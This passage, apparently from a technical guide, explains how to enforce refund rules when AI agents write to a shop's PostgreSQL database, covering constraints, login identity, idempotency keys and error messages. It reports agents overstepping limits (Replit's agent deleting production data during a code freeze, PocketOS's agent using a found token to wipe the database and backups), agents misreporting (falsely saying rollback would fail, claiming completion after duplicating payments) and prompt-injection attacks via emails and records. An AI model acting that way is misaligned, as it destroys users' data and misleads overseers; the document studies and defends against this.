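| The agent misremembers an amount | The agent's figure goes to the database, which needs a rule to catch it | The procedure can copy the figure from a record |
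| Staff ask for 300 corrections | One statement may be enough | The agent makes 300 calls or waits for a new procedure |
| A customer needs something nobody foresaw | The agent may be able to do it | A person has to handle it |

Limiting agents to predefined tools makes them less flexible. Laravel, the team behind a PHP framework, built a customer support agent with a separate tool for each kind of question. At about a dozen tools, the descriptions took up much of the model's prompt and the agent sometimes chose the wrong tool. It also failed on reasonable questions that nobody had written a tool for yet. Oracle (2026) similarly argues that predefined interfaces make agents less useful for analysis and require more round trips to the database.

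Laravel solved this with a single tool for reading data. The model names a table, columns and filters from approved lists, and ordinary code builds the query. The tool can't express complex joins, but it handled most support questions. It can't write to the database, and Laravel advises giving it a read-only database account as well.

For the shop, this suggests giving the agent broad read access but letting it write only through a few procedures. Unforeseen queries are common and mostly harmless if the agent is allowed to see the results, but a person should review any unforeseen way of moving money. The read-only account's function permissions also need checking, because in PostgreSQL a SELECT can call a function that writes, and a SECURITY DEFINER function can write to tables that the caller can't.

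### Take names from the login

Rule 6 forbids anyone from approving a refund they requested. An earlier CHECK compared the two names in the row. If the agent fills in both columns, it can write "Maria" and "Tom", and the check passes even if neither of them knows about the refund.

An example from Microsoft has this weakness. Its table of fraud decisions has a column for who made each decision, which might name an agent or an analyst called Jane. The agent's role is allowed to insert whole rows, so the agent fills in that column itself and could record a decision as Jane's.

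The database has to supply the names instead. If the refunds table is still empty, the shop can add:

```sql
ALTER TABLE refunds
    ADD COLUMN requested_by text NOT NULL DEFAULT session_user,
    ADD COLUMN approved_by  text,
    ADD CONSTRAINT approved_by_another CHECK (
        status = 'draft'
        OR (approved_by IS NOT NULL AND approved_by <> requested_by));

CREATE FUNCTION approve_refund(p_refund bigint) RETURNS void
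LANGUAGE plpgsql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = public, pg_temp AS $$
BEGIN
    UPDATE refunds
    SET status = 'approved', approved_by = session_user
    WHERE refund_no = p_refund AND status = 'draft';
    IF NOT FOUND THEN
        RAISE EXCEPTION 'refund % is not a draft', p_refund;
    END IF;
END
$$;
```

`session_user` is the role that logged in. `current_user` would be wrong here because inside a SECURITY DEFINER function it is the function's owner. `request_refund` doesn't set `requested_by`, so the column takes its default, which is the agent's login. `approve_refund` needs the same owner and revocation as `request_refund`, and only the staff who approve refunds should have permission to run it.

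When the agent requests a refund and Maria approves it under her own login, the two login names differ, so the database accepts the approval. If everyone connects through a shared account called `shop_app`, the names always match, so the database rejects every approval. A programmer may then be tempted to pass the names in as parameters, which would restore the original weakness.

Requiring different names for the requester and the approver also doesn't guarantee two independent decisions. If Maria's password is in a file that the agent can read, the agent can request a refund under its own login and approve it under hers. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "separation of privilege" for requiring two keys, as a safe-deposit box does. This works only if different people, programs or organisations hold the keys, so the approver's credentials should be somewhere the agent can't reach. A second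 agent that runs the same model may well make the same mistake, even though it has a different login.

### Carry the user's identity to the database

Separate logins suit a few agents and employees, but web applications usually serve thousands of customers through one shared database account. Several vendors now offer ways to tell the database which user each request is for.

Oracle published a description of Deep Data Security, a feature of Oracle AI Database 26ai, in April 2026. By the company's account, it works as follows:

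1. The user signs in to the organisation's identity system, which issues a digital token.
2. The database driver sends the token with every SQL statement that the agent runs.
3. The database validates the token and builds a record of the user's name, roles and other attributes, which only trusted code can alter.
4. The database rewrites the statement so that it reaches only the rows, columns and individual values that the user's policies allow.

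According to Oracle's technical brief, an agent can act for a user, under its own identity, or with a combination of both. Sensitive operations can stay off until a trusted procedure turns them on for only as long as they run. These are the vendor's claims, and the brief includes no measurements or tests of them.

Microsoft's SQL MCP Server, a program that connects agents to SQL Server, checks identity outside the database. It validates the user's token and stores the customer organisation's number in the session, where row-level policies read it. Cockroach Labs has the application store a similar number at the start of each transaction, so that a reused connection doesn't keep the previous customer's number.

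An agent can get round the resulting policies if it can change the stored number, although both companies say that no agent can get round them. Microsoft's demonstration switches from organisation 100 to organisation 200 within a session, with an ordinary command. SQL Server can lock the value for the rest of the connection, but the demonstration doesn't use that option. A PostgreSQL session can also change a setting such as `shop.customer_no` with an ordinary command. These designs therefore suit agents that call fixed tools or procedures. An agent that writes its own SQL needs an identity that the database verifies, from a separate login or a token of the kind Oracle describes.

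Oracle also lets customers exempt older applications from the policies while restricting agents. This makes adoption easier, but any agent that finds the password to an exempt application's account can bypass the policies.

For rule 6, the shop should record both the user and the agent at each step. Otherwise an agent might request a refund under its own identity and approve it on Maria's behalf, and the row would show two names even though one program made both decisions. Cockroach Labs also notes that a customer can hide instructions to the agent in their own records, and that row-level security won't stop the agent from following them with that customer's permissions.

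### Protect the hosting account and the backups

The protections described so far apply only to changes made through SQL. Constraints and database roles can't stop someone who controls the server, the disk or the hosting account from destroying the data without using SQL.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted production data while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing it. Fortune reported that the deleted records covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A code freeze was meant to prevent changes to the live system, but the agent still had the access to make them. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". The company began separating development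 and production databases automatically and improved its rollback system.

PocketOS, which supplies booking software to car rental firms, had a worse incident in April 2026. Its agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, found an access token for Railway, the company's hosting provider. According to PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), the agent used it to delete the production database and the backups on the same volume in a single request that took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

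Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that after more than 30 hours PocketOS still had no definite answer about whether its data could be recovered. It restored a three-month-old backup, which left significant gaps in its customers' data. Railway later recovered a more recent copy. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Railway's design for much of the damage but accepted that keeping a production key on a company computer had been a mistake.

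The project's written rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked, but nothing enforced them in Railway's interface for managing storage, where table constraints don't apply. The two incidents suggest a second checklist, for the layer beneath the database:

- Keep hosting credentials off any machine where an agent works. PocketOS's agent didn't need to break into anything, because the token was in a file it could read.
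- Limit each token to one environment and to the operations its job needs. Crane says that Railway's tokens carried permissions across all environments. If a provider offers nothing narrower, staging can have its own hosting account.
- Delay deletions on every route. Railway already did this in its dashboard and command-line tool, but the agent's request went to an older interface without the delay, which Railway has since added.
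- Keep backups under a separate account, with credentials that the production system doesn't hold. A backup on the same volume as the data protects against a bad update, but not against the loss of the volume.
- Practise restoring. After the similar deletion at DataTalks.Club, which took its hosting provider about a day to reverse, founder Alexey Grigorev added daily restore tests, more backups in more places and protection against deletion. Chandler notes that none of these measures changed the agent.
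- Give development and staging their own databases, with no password or network route to production. A code freeze should take away permission to write, because an instruction leaves the decision to the agent.

Restoring a backup can also let a duplicate refund through. Suppose the shop pays a refund at 10:45 and later restores its database to 10:30. The restored database has no record of that refund or its request number, so if an agent repeats the request, `one_refund_per_request` will allow a second refund. Before agents can write again, staff need to compare the restored refunds with the payment provider's records and add any that are missing.

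## Handling what the database cannot see

Rule 7 requires the payment provider to send the money once, and rule 8 requires the goods to have been faulty. A constraint can't check either, because it can only compare stored values with each other. If warehouse staff record the return of a kettle that never arrived, the row can still satisfy every constraint. A query may also find no matching events, either because none happened or because the database doesn't cover them, as Zhang notes.

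The database also cannot check what the customer meant. Someone who writes "please sort out my kettle" may want a refund, a repair or a replacement, and a refund of 30 is a valid row in all three cases.

### A payment whose reply never arrives

Suppose Maria has approved the refund of 30 for return 71, which has request number R-20. The agent has a tool that asks the provider to pay it.

1. The tool sends the provider a request for 30.
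2. The provider pays the customer.
3. The reply gets lost on the way back, and the tool reports a timeout.
4. The agent tries again, and the provider pays another 30.

The database still holds one refund of 30 and satisfies every constraint, but the customer has received 60.

The agent could look up recent payments before trying again. This works if the first payment is already on the provider's list. If the provider is still processing the first request, the payment won't be on the list yet, so the agent sends a second request and both go through.

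Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proved that checking the provider's list of payments cannot fully prevent duplicate payments after a timeout. Suppose the agent always completes the payment within a time T of the timeout if the provider never carried out the first request. To do that, it must send a second request. Now suppose the provider does carry out the first request, but after a delay δ, and new payments take a time λ to appear on the list. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the first request had failed, so it sends a second one and the customer gets two payments. Waiting solves the problem only if the provider guarantees a maximum delay, and few providers document one.

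An idempotency key prevents duplicate payments. The client sends this request number with the payment and repeats it on every retry. The provider carries out at most one request with each key and answers any repeat with the original result. If the delayed request and the retry both carry the key R-20, only one of them can move money.

Li tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email and similar jobs, in 25,930 runs. When the action had succeeded but the reply was missing, the strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for weaker models. When the original request was still in progress, the strongest models duplicated it in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%, because the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to investigate.

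Letting the agents attach a key to every write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried. When code attached the keys automatically, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once rose to 99%. Agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something, so the shop can't rely on them to notice.

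### A table of pending payments

The shop also has to keep its own records in step with the provider's. If a program pays first and then crashes, the money has gone but the database has no record of it. If it records the payment first and then crashes, the customer may never get paid. A transaction can't include the provider, but it can include an instruction to pay:

```sql
CREATE TABLE payouts (
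    refund_no     bigint PRIMARY KEY REFERENCES refunds,
    request_no    text NOT NULL UNIQUE,
    amount        integer NOT NULL CHECK (amount > 0),
    provider_ref  text UNIQUE
);
```

The function `approve_refund` gets one more statement, after it has confirmed that the refund was a draft:

```sql
INSERT INTO payouts (refund_no, request_no, amount)
SELECT refund_no, request_no, amount
FROM refunds WHERE refund_no = p_refund;
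```

The approval and the instruction now commit together or not at all. Programmers call such a table a transactional outbox. A program called the payment worker looks for rows without a provider reference and sends each payment with its request number as the key. When the provider confirms the payment, the worker uses one transaction to store the reference and mark the refund as paid.

| What goes wrong | What the database holds | What happens next |
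|---|---|---|
| The server fails before the approval commits | A draft and no payout | Nothing, until Maria approves it again |
| The worker crashes before sending the request | A pending payout | The worker sends it after restarting |
| The provider pays, but the reply gets lost | A pending payout | The worker repeats R-20 and gets the original result |
| The provider is still processing the request when the worker repeats it | A pending payout | The provider carries out only one of the two |
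| The worker crashes before recording the reply | A pending payout | The worker repeats R-20 and records the original result |

The payouts table stores its own copy of the amount so that every attempt is identical. In Li's simulated billing service, which is modeled on the payment company Stripe, reusing a key with a different amount produces an error. Once a payout exists, the refund must not return to draft for correction, because the money may already be on its way.

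Ordinary code should choose the key, because a model's choice can depend on how the prompt labels the options. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and an extra one after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

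The code also needs a suitable formula for the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its inputs and a time window. In the shop, a retry after the window ended or a second agent working on the same complaint would get a new key, and the customer could be paid twice. Using the refund's request number as the key avoids both problems. It also helps if the shop restores an old backup and an agent repeats a lost request, because the provider may still recognise R-20.

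All this depends on the provider honouring keys. If it doesn't, the worker should try once and pass any uncertain result to a person, who can ask the provider what happened. The worker should also be the only program with the provider's password, because a script that calls the provider directly bypasses the payouts table.

### Actions that cannot be rolled back

A database can discard an uncommitted row as if it had never existed. Outside the database, the shop can often only compensate, which means taking a second action that counteracts the first, such as cancelling a courier it has booked. A saga, an idea from 1987, is a sequence of steps that each have a compensating step. If a step fails, a program runs the compensating steps for the completed ones in reverse order.

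Compensation doesn't erase what happened. The courier may charge a cancellation fee, and a customer who received 60 instead of 30 may have spent the extra 30. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no compensation.

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a program that sits between agents and their tools and treats each action according to whether it can undo or delay it:

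| Kind of action | Example | When the agent calls the tool | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Booking a hotel | It runs at once | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Easy to postpone | Changing a local file | Atomix holds the change back | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | Sending an email | Atomix holds the call and tells the agent it is queued | The email never goes out |

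A payment with an idempotency key can run at once, like a reversible action. When all the agent's calls have finished, the program running the task seals it so that no more actions can be added. Atomix then waits until no earlier task can still affect the same resources before releasing the irreversible actions, so a traveller doesn't get a confirmation email for a holiday whose flight booking failed.

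In 500 trials where an email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, while a saga sent 400. Two older methods also sent none, but each needed more code for every tool. A simpler method, which replays a task from a saved point, sent 200. Atomix's result depends on correct labels, and when the researchers deliberately labelled the email as reversible, 300 of the 500 went out. In another test, with faults injected into 30% of tool calls, Atomix finished 57% of customer service tasks without leaving stray effects, and the replay method finished 53%. With only 30 tasks each, that difference is too small to show which is better.

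Atomix can't control calls that bypass it. It also can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together, because the second may fail after the first has taken effect. Only the outside services can solve this, by letting callers prepare an action and confirm it later.

Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, set out what such services should offer. Each task would carry an identifier through every system it touches, and its idempotency keys would derive from that identifier. The program coordinating the agents would record everything a task read and wrote, along with the compensations for anything it couldn't roll back. Outside services would:

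- accept the identifier and be able to reverse everything done under it
- make writes provisional until confirmed, or provide a compensation
- let a write depend on the data that the task read still being current
- declare whether each operation only reads, is safe to repeat or can be reversed
- let agents try changes on private copies

This is mostly a proposal, and the experiments with it involve teams of coding agents, not payments. It also calls for services to report when an action has taken effect, not just when they have accepted the request. The payment worker needs that confirmation before it marks a refund as paid.

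For now, the shop should do the reversible steps first and the irreversible ones last. It should also leave an uncertain refund in the running total until the provider confirms that the payment has permanently failed. Removing it earlier would make room for another refund, and both could be paid. The foreign key in the payouts table helps by blocking deletion of the refund.

### Whether the goods were faulty

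For rule 8, the shop can have a person approve each refund, check an independent source, or limit how much it pays without checking.

Maria can catch an odd claim, but if she sees only the agent's summary, she can judge only whether it is plausible. If she has 400 refunds to approve in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. Lin and colleagues call this a responsibility paradox, because models let an organisation do far more without a matching increase in people's ability to understand and answer for what it does. Zhang cites research in which analysts missed plausible-looking errors in AI-assisted work. Making people think before accepting an answer reduced this over-reliance but made the systems harder to use.

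An independent source adds evidence, as when a warehouse employee plugs in the kettle and learns something that neither Maria nor the agent knows. The inspection record is no longer independent if the agent fills it in from the customer's description. A second language model reading the same conversation also adds little, because it has no new evidence, and Zhang points to studies in which models from different companies made correlated errors. Inspection also takes time and may cost more than a cheap item is worth.

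A limit doesn't establish whether goods are faulty, but it caps the cost of being wrong. If the shop pays up to 20 without an inspection and allows 200 such refunds a month, false claims among them can cost at most 4,000 a month. The limit on each refund can be a constraint. Suppose the refunds table is still empty and warehouse staff add a row to an inspections table only when they find that goods are faulty:

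```sql
CREATE TABLE inspections (
    return_no     bigint PRIMARY KEY REFERENCES returns,
    inspected_by  text NOT NULL DEFAULT session_user
);

ALTER TABLE refunds
    ADD COLUMN inspected_return bigint REFERENCES inspections,
    ADD CONSTRAINT large_refund_inspected CHECK (
        status = 'draft' OR amount <= 20
        OR (inspected_return IS NOT NULL
            AND inspected_return = return_no));
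```

When Maria approves a refund, `approve_refund` looks for an inspection of the same return and fills in the new column. If there is no inspection, the database rejects the approval of any refund above 20. The agent's account doesn't have permission to write to the inspections table.

The agent can't avoid the limit by splitting one return into two refunds, because each refund has to match a whole return. A customer can still send items back separately and make several small claims. A limit per customer or per month would catch that, but it covers many rows, so it needs a running total like the one for each order.

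These methods work best together. The limit determines which claims to inspect, the inspection provides the evidence, and Maria has time for the cases where the evidence doesn't match the claim.

### Checks before anything runs

Tool handlers and gateways can use information that the database never stores, and they can also stop an action outside the database before it starts. *Harness Engineering*, by rickhigh, describes a check that runs after the model has chosen the tool's inputs but before the tool runs. If the agent requests a $750 refund and the cap is $500, the check blocks the call and refers the agent to a manager.

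Some rules concern the order or number of calls. PGXN's *Agentic AI Guardrails, Guidance, and Database Policy* (2026), a set of design notes for a PostgreSQL extension, lists human approval before a transfer and no more than three data exports an hour. To enforce these rules, the gateway must keep information about earlier calls, known as state. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that Cedar, a policy language that Amazon offers for agents, is stateless by design, which limits its use for rules about sequences. *Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that checks each proposed call against its current state, then updates that state when an allowed call returns.

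The gateway built by Yu and colleagues, which sharply reduced policy violations in the airline and shop tests, also worked on payments. Ordinary code checks each call against fixed rules in microseconds, relying only on what the user has said and what tools have returned, never on the agent's own claims. In a simulated bank, attackers hid instructions in data the agent would read, telling it to send them money. One rule allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before.

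None of the 288 attacks succeeded with the gateway, compared with 46.5% without it. A payments database would probably have accepted the attackers' transfers, since an attacker's account number can be as valid as any other. A rival system that had a model write a new policy for each request let 5.6% of the attacks through. Most of its failures came from requests such as paying a bill "like last month", which don't name the recipient.

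The gateway's rule had drawbacks too. In 8 of the 288 attacks, the agent sent the payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed. The gateway also blocked a legitimate bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill itself. Without an attack, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks with the gateway and 79.2% without it, though with only 16 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

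### Rules compiled into tools, and tools nobody planned

A developer can also build the rules into the only tools that can write to the database. Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) did this for chemistry in *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*. They started with an ontology, a formal description of the things in a field and how they may relate. A model converted it into tools for adding facts to a database, with checks built in. The tool that records a temperature, for instance, checks the number and its unit before storing anything. If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and can try again.

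The agent used these tools to extract the steps, chemicals and products from 30 papers about making a class of cage-like molecules. Compared with records that people had prepared, about a sixth of what it recorded was wrong (84.4% precision), and it missed about a fifth of what it should have found (80.8% recall). Everything it recorded for the chemicals used in reactions was right, but it found only 58.2% of them. When the researchers turned off the explanations and the checks behind them, the agent recorded fewer complete steps.

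The tools could reject a temperature in the wrong unit, but not a plausible temperature that the agent had misread. The tests also covered only one ontology and one small collection of papers, so they don't show how well the method would work for refunds.

Tools with built-in rules protect only the actions that somebody planned. Lin and colleagues describe this as a dilemma. If developers fix the set of tools in advance, the set is safe but incomplete, because the agent can't do anything they didn't foresee. If the agent can create new tools, as an earlier Minecraft-playing agent did, it can do anything, but the set is unlimited and its safety depends on trusting the model.

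Their remedy, final enforcement in the storage layer, works for changes to stored data but not for rule 7, because a tool that the agent has just written could call the payment provider without touching the database. Credentials can enforce that rule instead, because no tool the agent writes can pay anyone if only the payment worker has the password.

### Giving each obligation to a component that can meet it

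Zhang offers a general way to divide this work. An agent's answer or action carries up to nine obligations, such as doing what the user meant and stating only what the data supports. The main advice is to "allocate each obligation to the component that can discharge it". Meeting an obligation may take a design that makes the failure impossible, a deterministic check, a statistical guarantee, monitoring afterwards or a person's judgement. Five of the nine obligations matter most for a refund:

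| Obligation | What it means for the refund | Who or what can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The customer wanted a refund, not a replacement | The customer, if asked |
| Admissibility | The call uses a permitted tool and an existing return | The gateway and the database |
| Correct execution | The running total includes every refund on the order | The database |
| Faithful claims | The agent says "paid" only if the payment went through | Code that checks the message against the payouts table |
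| Safe effects | The customer gets one authorised payment | The payment worker and the provider |

A better model may misread customers less often, but it can't report that a payment went through if the provider has never confirmed it. The database can store the provider's confirmation but can't work out what the customer meant, so Zhang treats intent as unconfirmed by default. Asking about everything would be tiresome, so Zhang suggests, among other things, working out the result of each plausible interpretation with little computation and asking only if the results differ. A refund and a replacement differ, so the agent should ask which one the customer wants for the kettle.

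The other checks limit the damage from a bad plan but don't make bad plans less likely. Zhang would let agents explore freely and would apply the checks at commit points, such as when a payment goes out or a customer gets an answer. Zhang argues for this using other people's research, but didn't build the whole system or measure how well it works.

### Stores with no common commit point

Programs that write to a data lake or lakehouse may not share a commit point where a check could reject a write. If the shop's refunds were in a store without one, two programs could each write a file containing request R-20, and neither write would fail.

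For this situation, Kalumin and Deshpande propose a monitor that receives copies of the changes and keeps the same kind of summary as a constraint index, such as a list of request numbers already in use. If the monitor fails, it can rebuild the summary from a saved version of the data and then apply the later changes. It must also handle data that already breaks the rules. An ordinary unique index holds one row per request number, but the monitor needs to record both copies of R-20 so somebody can decide which to keep. Kalumin and Deshpande leave that part to future work.

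The monitor can also keep bad data from spreading. For example, new files could go into a holding area, and reports would use only those that had passed the checks. This delays the data and works only if nobody reads the holding area directly. For refunds, even a short delay in finding a duplicate may be too long, because the payment worker could already have sent the money. The shop should therefore keep refunds and payouts in the transactional database, then copy them to the lake for analysis.

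## Refusing a write so that the agent can correct it

Suppose the warehouse records one more return on order 1001 and types its value as 50. The customer paid 100 and has already received 60, so when the agent requests the refund, the database blocks it because the running total would reach 110. The data is safe, but the customer is still waiting, and the agent's next step depends largely on the reply it gets.

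### Four responses to the same refund

| Response | What the agent sees | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An error cancels the transaction | An error code and a message | The agent repeats the request, or assumes that earlier steps in the transaction took effect |
| The statement changes no rows | Success, with a count of 0 | The agent tells the customer that the money is coming |
| The database removes only the offending rows | Success, with a lower count than expected | The agent doesn't know which refund is missing |
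| A program sets the refund aside for review | A notice that a person will decide | The agent sends it again, or nobody reviews it |

An error is the hardest response for an agent to overlook, but it also undoes every valid change in the transaction. PostgreSQL then rejects every later statement until the program rolls back, so an agent that keeps sending statements gets repeated errors about an aborted transaction. The tool handler should roll back immediately and return only the first error.

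In Kalumin and Deshpande's probe, most of the SQL that models wrote when the prompt stated the rules would have changed no rows. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes a data analysis system that handles a similar problem with reads. When a filtered query succeeds but returns nothing, the system inspects the values and join keys and adds a diagnosis. The agent then decides whether to accept the empty result, which may be correct. For a refund, the handler asked for one new row, so a count of 0 can't be correct and the handler should treat it as a failure.

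Removing rows can cause duplicate writes when an agent inserts a batch. If the agent inserts three refunds and a policy removes one, the reply shows only that two rows were inserted. An agent that notices may resend all three with new request numbers and refund two customers twice. Adding `RETURNING request_no` to the insert lets the handler work out which refund is missing. Removal can suit imports of unrelated rows, but not inserts of rows that belong together, such as the two halves of a split refund.

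A trigger can't quarantine the refund in a holding table and also raise an error, because the error would undo the save. The handler has to catch the error and store the request in a new transaction. The holding table needs its own unique request number, so that a repeated request doesn't create a second review. All the constraints still apply when Maria releases the refund, so somebody must first correct the return record.

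For the refund limit, the error is the best default. The handler can add a quarantine entry when a person could settle the case.

### What the error should contain

An error from PostgreSQL has a severity, a code and a short message, and sometimes a detail and a hint. If the error involves a constraint, PostgreSQL can also send the constraint's name in a separate field, so a program doesn't have to extract it from text that may be in another language. PostgreSQL guarantees this field only for errors whose codes begin with 23, which cover integrity violations. Psycopg, a Python library for PostgreSQL, exposes these fields as attributes such as `sqlstate`, `constraint_name` and `message_hint`.

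Error details can get lost before they reach the model. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, caused 21 failures on ten servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In 18 cases, a machine-readable field showed that the call had failed. No such field gave a specific cause or a repair, though the accompanying prose often contained more. A refund handler should therefore pass on the database's error code, constraint name, detail and hint as well as its message.

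By default, the running total's CHECK produces this error:

```
ERROR:  new row for relation "orders" violates check constraint "refunded_within_paid"
DETAIL:  Failing row contains (1001, 100, 110).
```

This error message is accurate but unhelpful. The agent wrote to the refunds table, but the message is about orders, and its three numbers have no labels. An agent could reasonably conclude that the order needs fixing and try to raise the amount paid.

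The trigger function `keep_refund_total` can replace the message. The block below takes the place of the update that adds the new refund, and the function must declare `paid` and `done` as integers:

```sql
BEGIN
    UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + NEW.amount
    WHERE order_no = NEW.order_no;
EXCEPTION WHEN check_violation THEN
    SELECT amount_paid, refunded INTO paid, done
    FROM orders WHERE order_no = NEW.order_no;
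    RAISE EXCEPTION 'refund of % refused: order % has % left to refund',
        NEW.amount, NEW.order_no, paid - done
    USING ERRCODE = 'check_violation',
          CONSTRAINT = 'refunded_within_paid',
          DETAIL = format('Paid %s, refunded so far %s.', paid, done),
          HINT = 'Do not repeat this request. Check the return number, '
                 'then ask staff to review the order.';
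END;
```

The agent now gets:

```
ERROR:  refund of 50 refused: order 1001 has 40 left to refund
DETAIL:  Paid 100, refunded so far 60.
HINT:  Do not repeat this request. Check the return number, then ask staff to review the order.
```

Every writer gets this message, including a script that skips the handler. Without the ERRCODE and CONSTRAINT lines, PostgreSQL would send the general code P0001 and no constraint name, as it does for the earlier trigger `paid_stays_paid`. A handler could then tell the rules apart only by reading the message text.

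The hint doesn't suggest a refund of 40 because an agent might follow the suggestion even though nobody has decided that the customer is owed 40. The amount also has to match the return record.

### Repeating a request or changing it

Some errors mean that the same request will probably work in a moment. Others mean that it never will. The code usually settles which is which:

| Error | What has happened | What to do |
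|---|---|---|
| 40001, serialization failure, or 40P01, deadlock | PostgreSQL undid the transaction because of other writers | The handler repeats the whole transaction, up to a fixed number of times |
| 23505 on `one_refund_per_request` | A refund with this request number exists | The handler fetches that refund and compares it |
| 23503 on `refund_has_order` | The order doesn't exist | The agent looks up the order number |
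| 23514 on `refunded_within_paid` | The order has too little left to refund | The agent checks the return, then asks staff |
| 42501, insufficient privilege | The account may not do this | The agent stops and reports it |
| No reply | The refund may or may not exist | The handler repeats the request with the same number |

Error handlers should check the error code because the wording of the message varies. Bytebase's *ERROR 40001* lists several messages for a serialization failure, and only one includes the hint that the transaction "might succeed if retried". Handlers sometimes also need the constraint's name to tell whether a retry could work. PostgreSQL's manual says that retrying a duplicate-key error is appropriate in some cases. If two programs choose the same next free invoice number, the one whose insert fails can pick another. But a repeated refund request must keep its number,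 so retrying the insert would fail every time.

If an agent mistakes a broken rule for a temporary fault, it can keep resending the refund of 50 until it runs out of steps. Very small models are especially prone to this. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than those most agents use. Seeing a call fail raised the models' probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the conversation, regardless of the result.

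The opposite mistake can duplicate work. Suppose a serialization failure reaches the model while the handler is still retrying request R-21. The model treats R-21 as faulty and sends the same refund again as R-22. If the amount still refundable on the order covers both, and no other rule links a refund to a single return, the database commits both.

Automatically retrying after every error is no better. In Li's tests, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50% when software silently repeated requests after timeouts and server errors. A transaction is safe to retry after a serialization failure because none of its changes took effect. After a timeout, the changes may have taken effect, so the handler needs a request number or key to avoid applying them twice, as with payments.

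*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studied how 13 open models reacted to temporary errors, correctable errors and errors that no retry could fix. The right response to a temporary error was to repeat the call, but with an ordinary error message, five of the six models in the first study did so at most 37% of the time. A note that described the failure and stated the next step helped most models.

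The note's position also mattered. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors when it got the plain message, but after only 2% when the note replaced the failed call in the conversation. When the failed call stayed and the same note followed it, the model stopped after 100% of these errors. Removing failed calls to save space can therefore make an agent less likely to stop when it should.

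Their software classified each error by its wording. On one benchmark, it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of errors and wrong advice for 3.9%. A program given the type of each error raised success by a further 17 to 19 points. A refund handler can get most of this information from the error code that PostgreSQL supplies.

### How well agents repair rejected actions

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested what an error message should contain, using 50 small text adventure games. A program checked each plan and allowed four attempts per game.

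| Feedback after a bad plan | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| "Command 1 is not admissible", or similar | 14 | 8 |
| The position and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus the permitted commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus the permitted commands, in JSON | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all the difference came from listing what was permitted rather than from the format. More attempts didn't make up for a vague message. On 15 of the games, neither model won more of them with eight attempts than with four when it got only the basic error. For a status column, a handler can list the allowed values. A refund is harder because every value from 1 to 40 is permitted, but most are wrong.

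Agents can often repair a faulty database query. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) reports that a system for writing graph database queries recovered 91.7% of failed queries, averaged over six models. These queries only read data, so a wrong guess could not change the database.

Feedback can't help if the agent has no way to express the correction. *EvoUndo* (2026) studied agents that modify their own supporting software and must be able to undo each change. Even generic feedback led to repairs for 104 of 120 planted defects. But the agents repaired none of 197 naturally occurring failures, whatever feedback they got, while they had to describe their recovery steps in the original format. In the shop, an agent that can pass only a return number to `request_refund` can't correct the warehouse's 50, so the hint sends the agent to staff.

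The fullest test of combining enforcement with explanation is *Environment Steering*, the Columbia system that treats each tool call as an insert into a table. In one example, a user asks an agent to reorder a shirt. The agent reads recent emails to get a verification code for checkout, and one of them contains an advertisement telling it to buy diet pills. A policy requires any product in the cart to come from the user's order history, so the system blocks the pills. It replies with the rule the call broke, an explanation, and the tables the agent should take its values from. The agent then resubmits the call with values from those tables.

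Summers and colleagues compared three replies on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, coding and everyday tasks with hidden malicious instructions. The agent used Qwen3 235B, and the changes are in percentage points compared with no enforcement:

| After a violation | Change in tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The system ends the task | −36.2 | About 0% |
| The agent continues, told only that it violated a policy | −10.5 | About 0% |
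| The agent continues with the specific explanation | +6.5 | About 0% |

All three stopped the attacks, because the rule blocked the action regardless of the message. The message determined how many users still got what they had asked for. With explanations, the agent completed 61% of the tasks, and none of the nine other defences the researchers tried combined such a high completion rate with so few successful attacks.

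Across four benchmarks and five open models, enforcement with explanations cut attack success rates from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. Average task success rose by 12.7 points on AgentDojo's office tasks. Success fell for one model, Kimi K2.5, which was already nearly perfect on those tasks, because some policies blocked safe actions.

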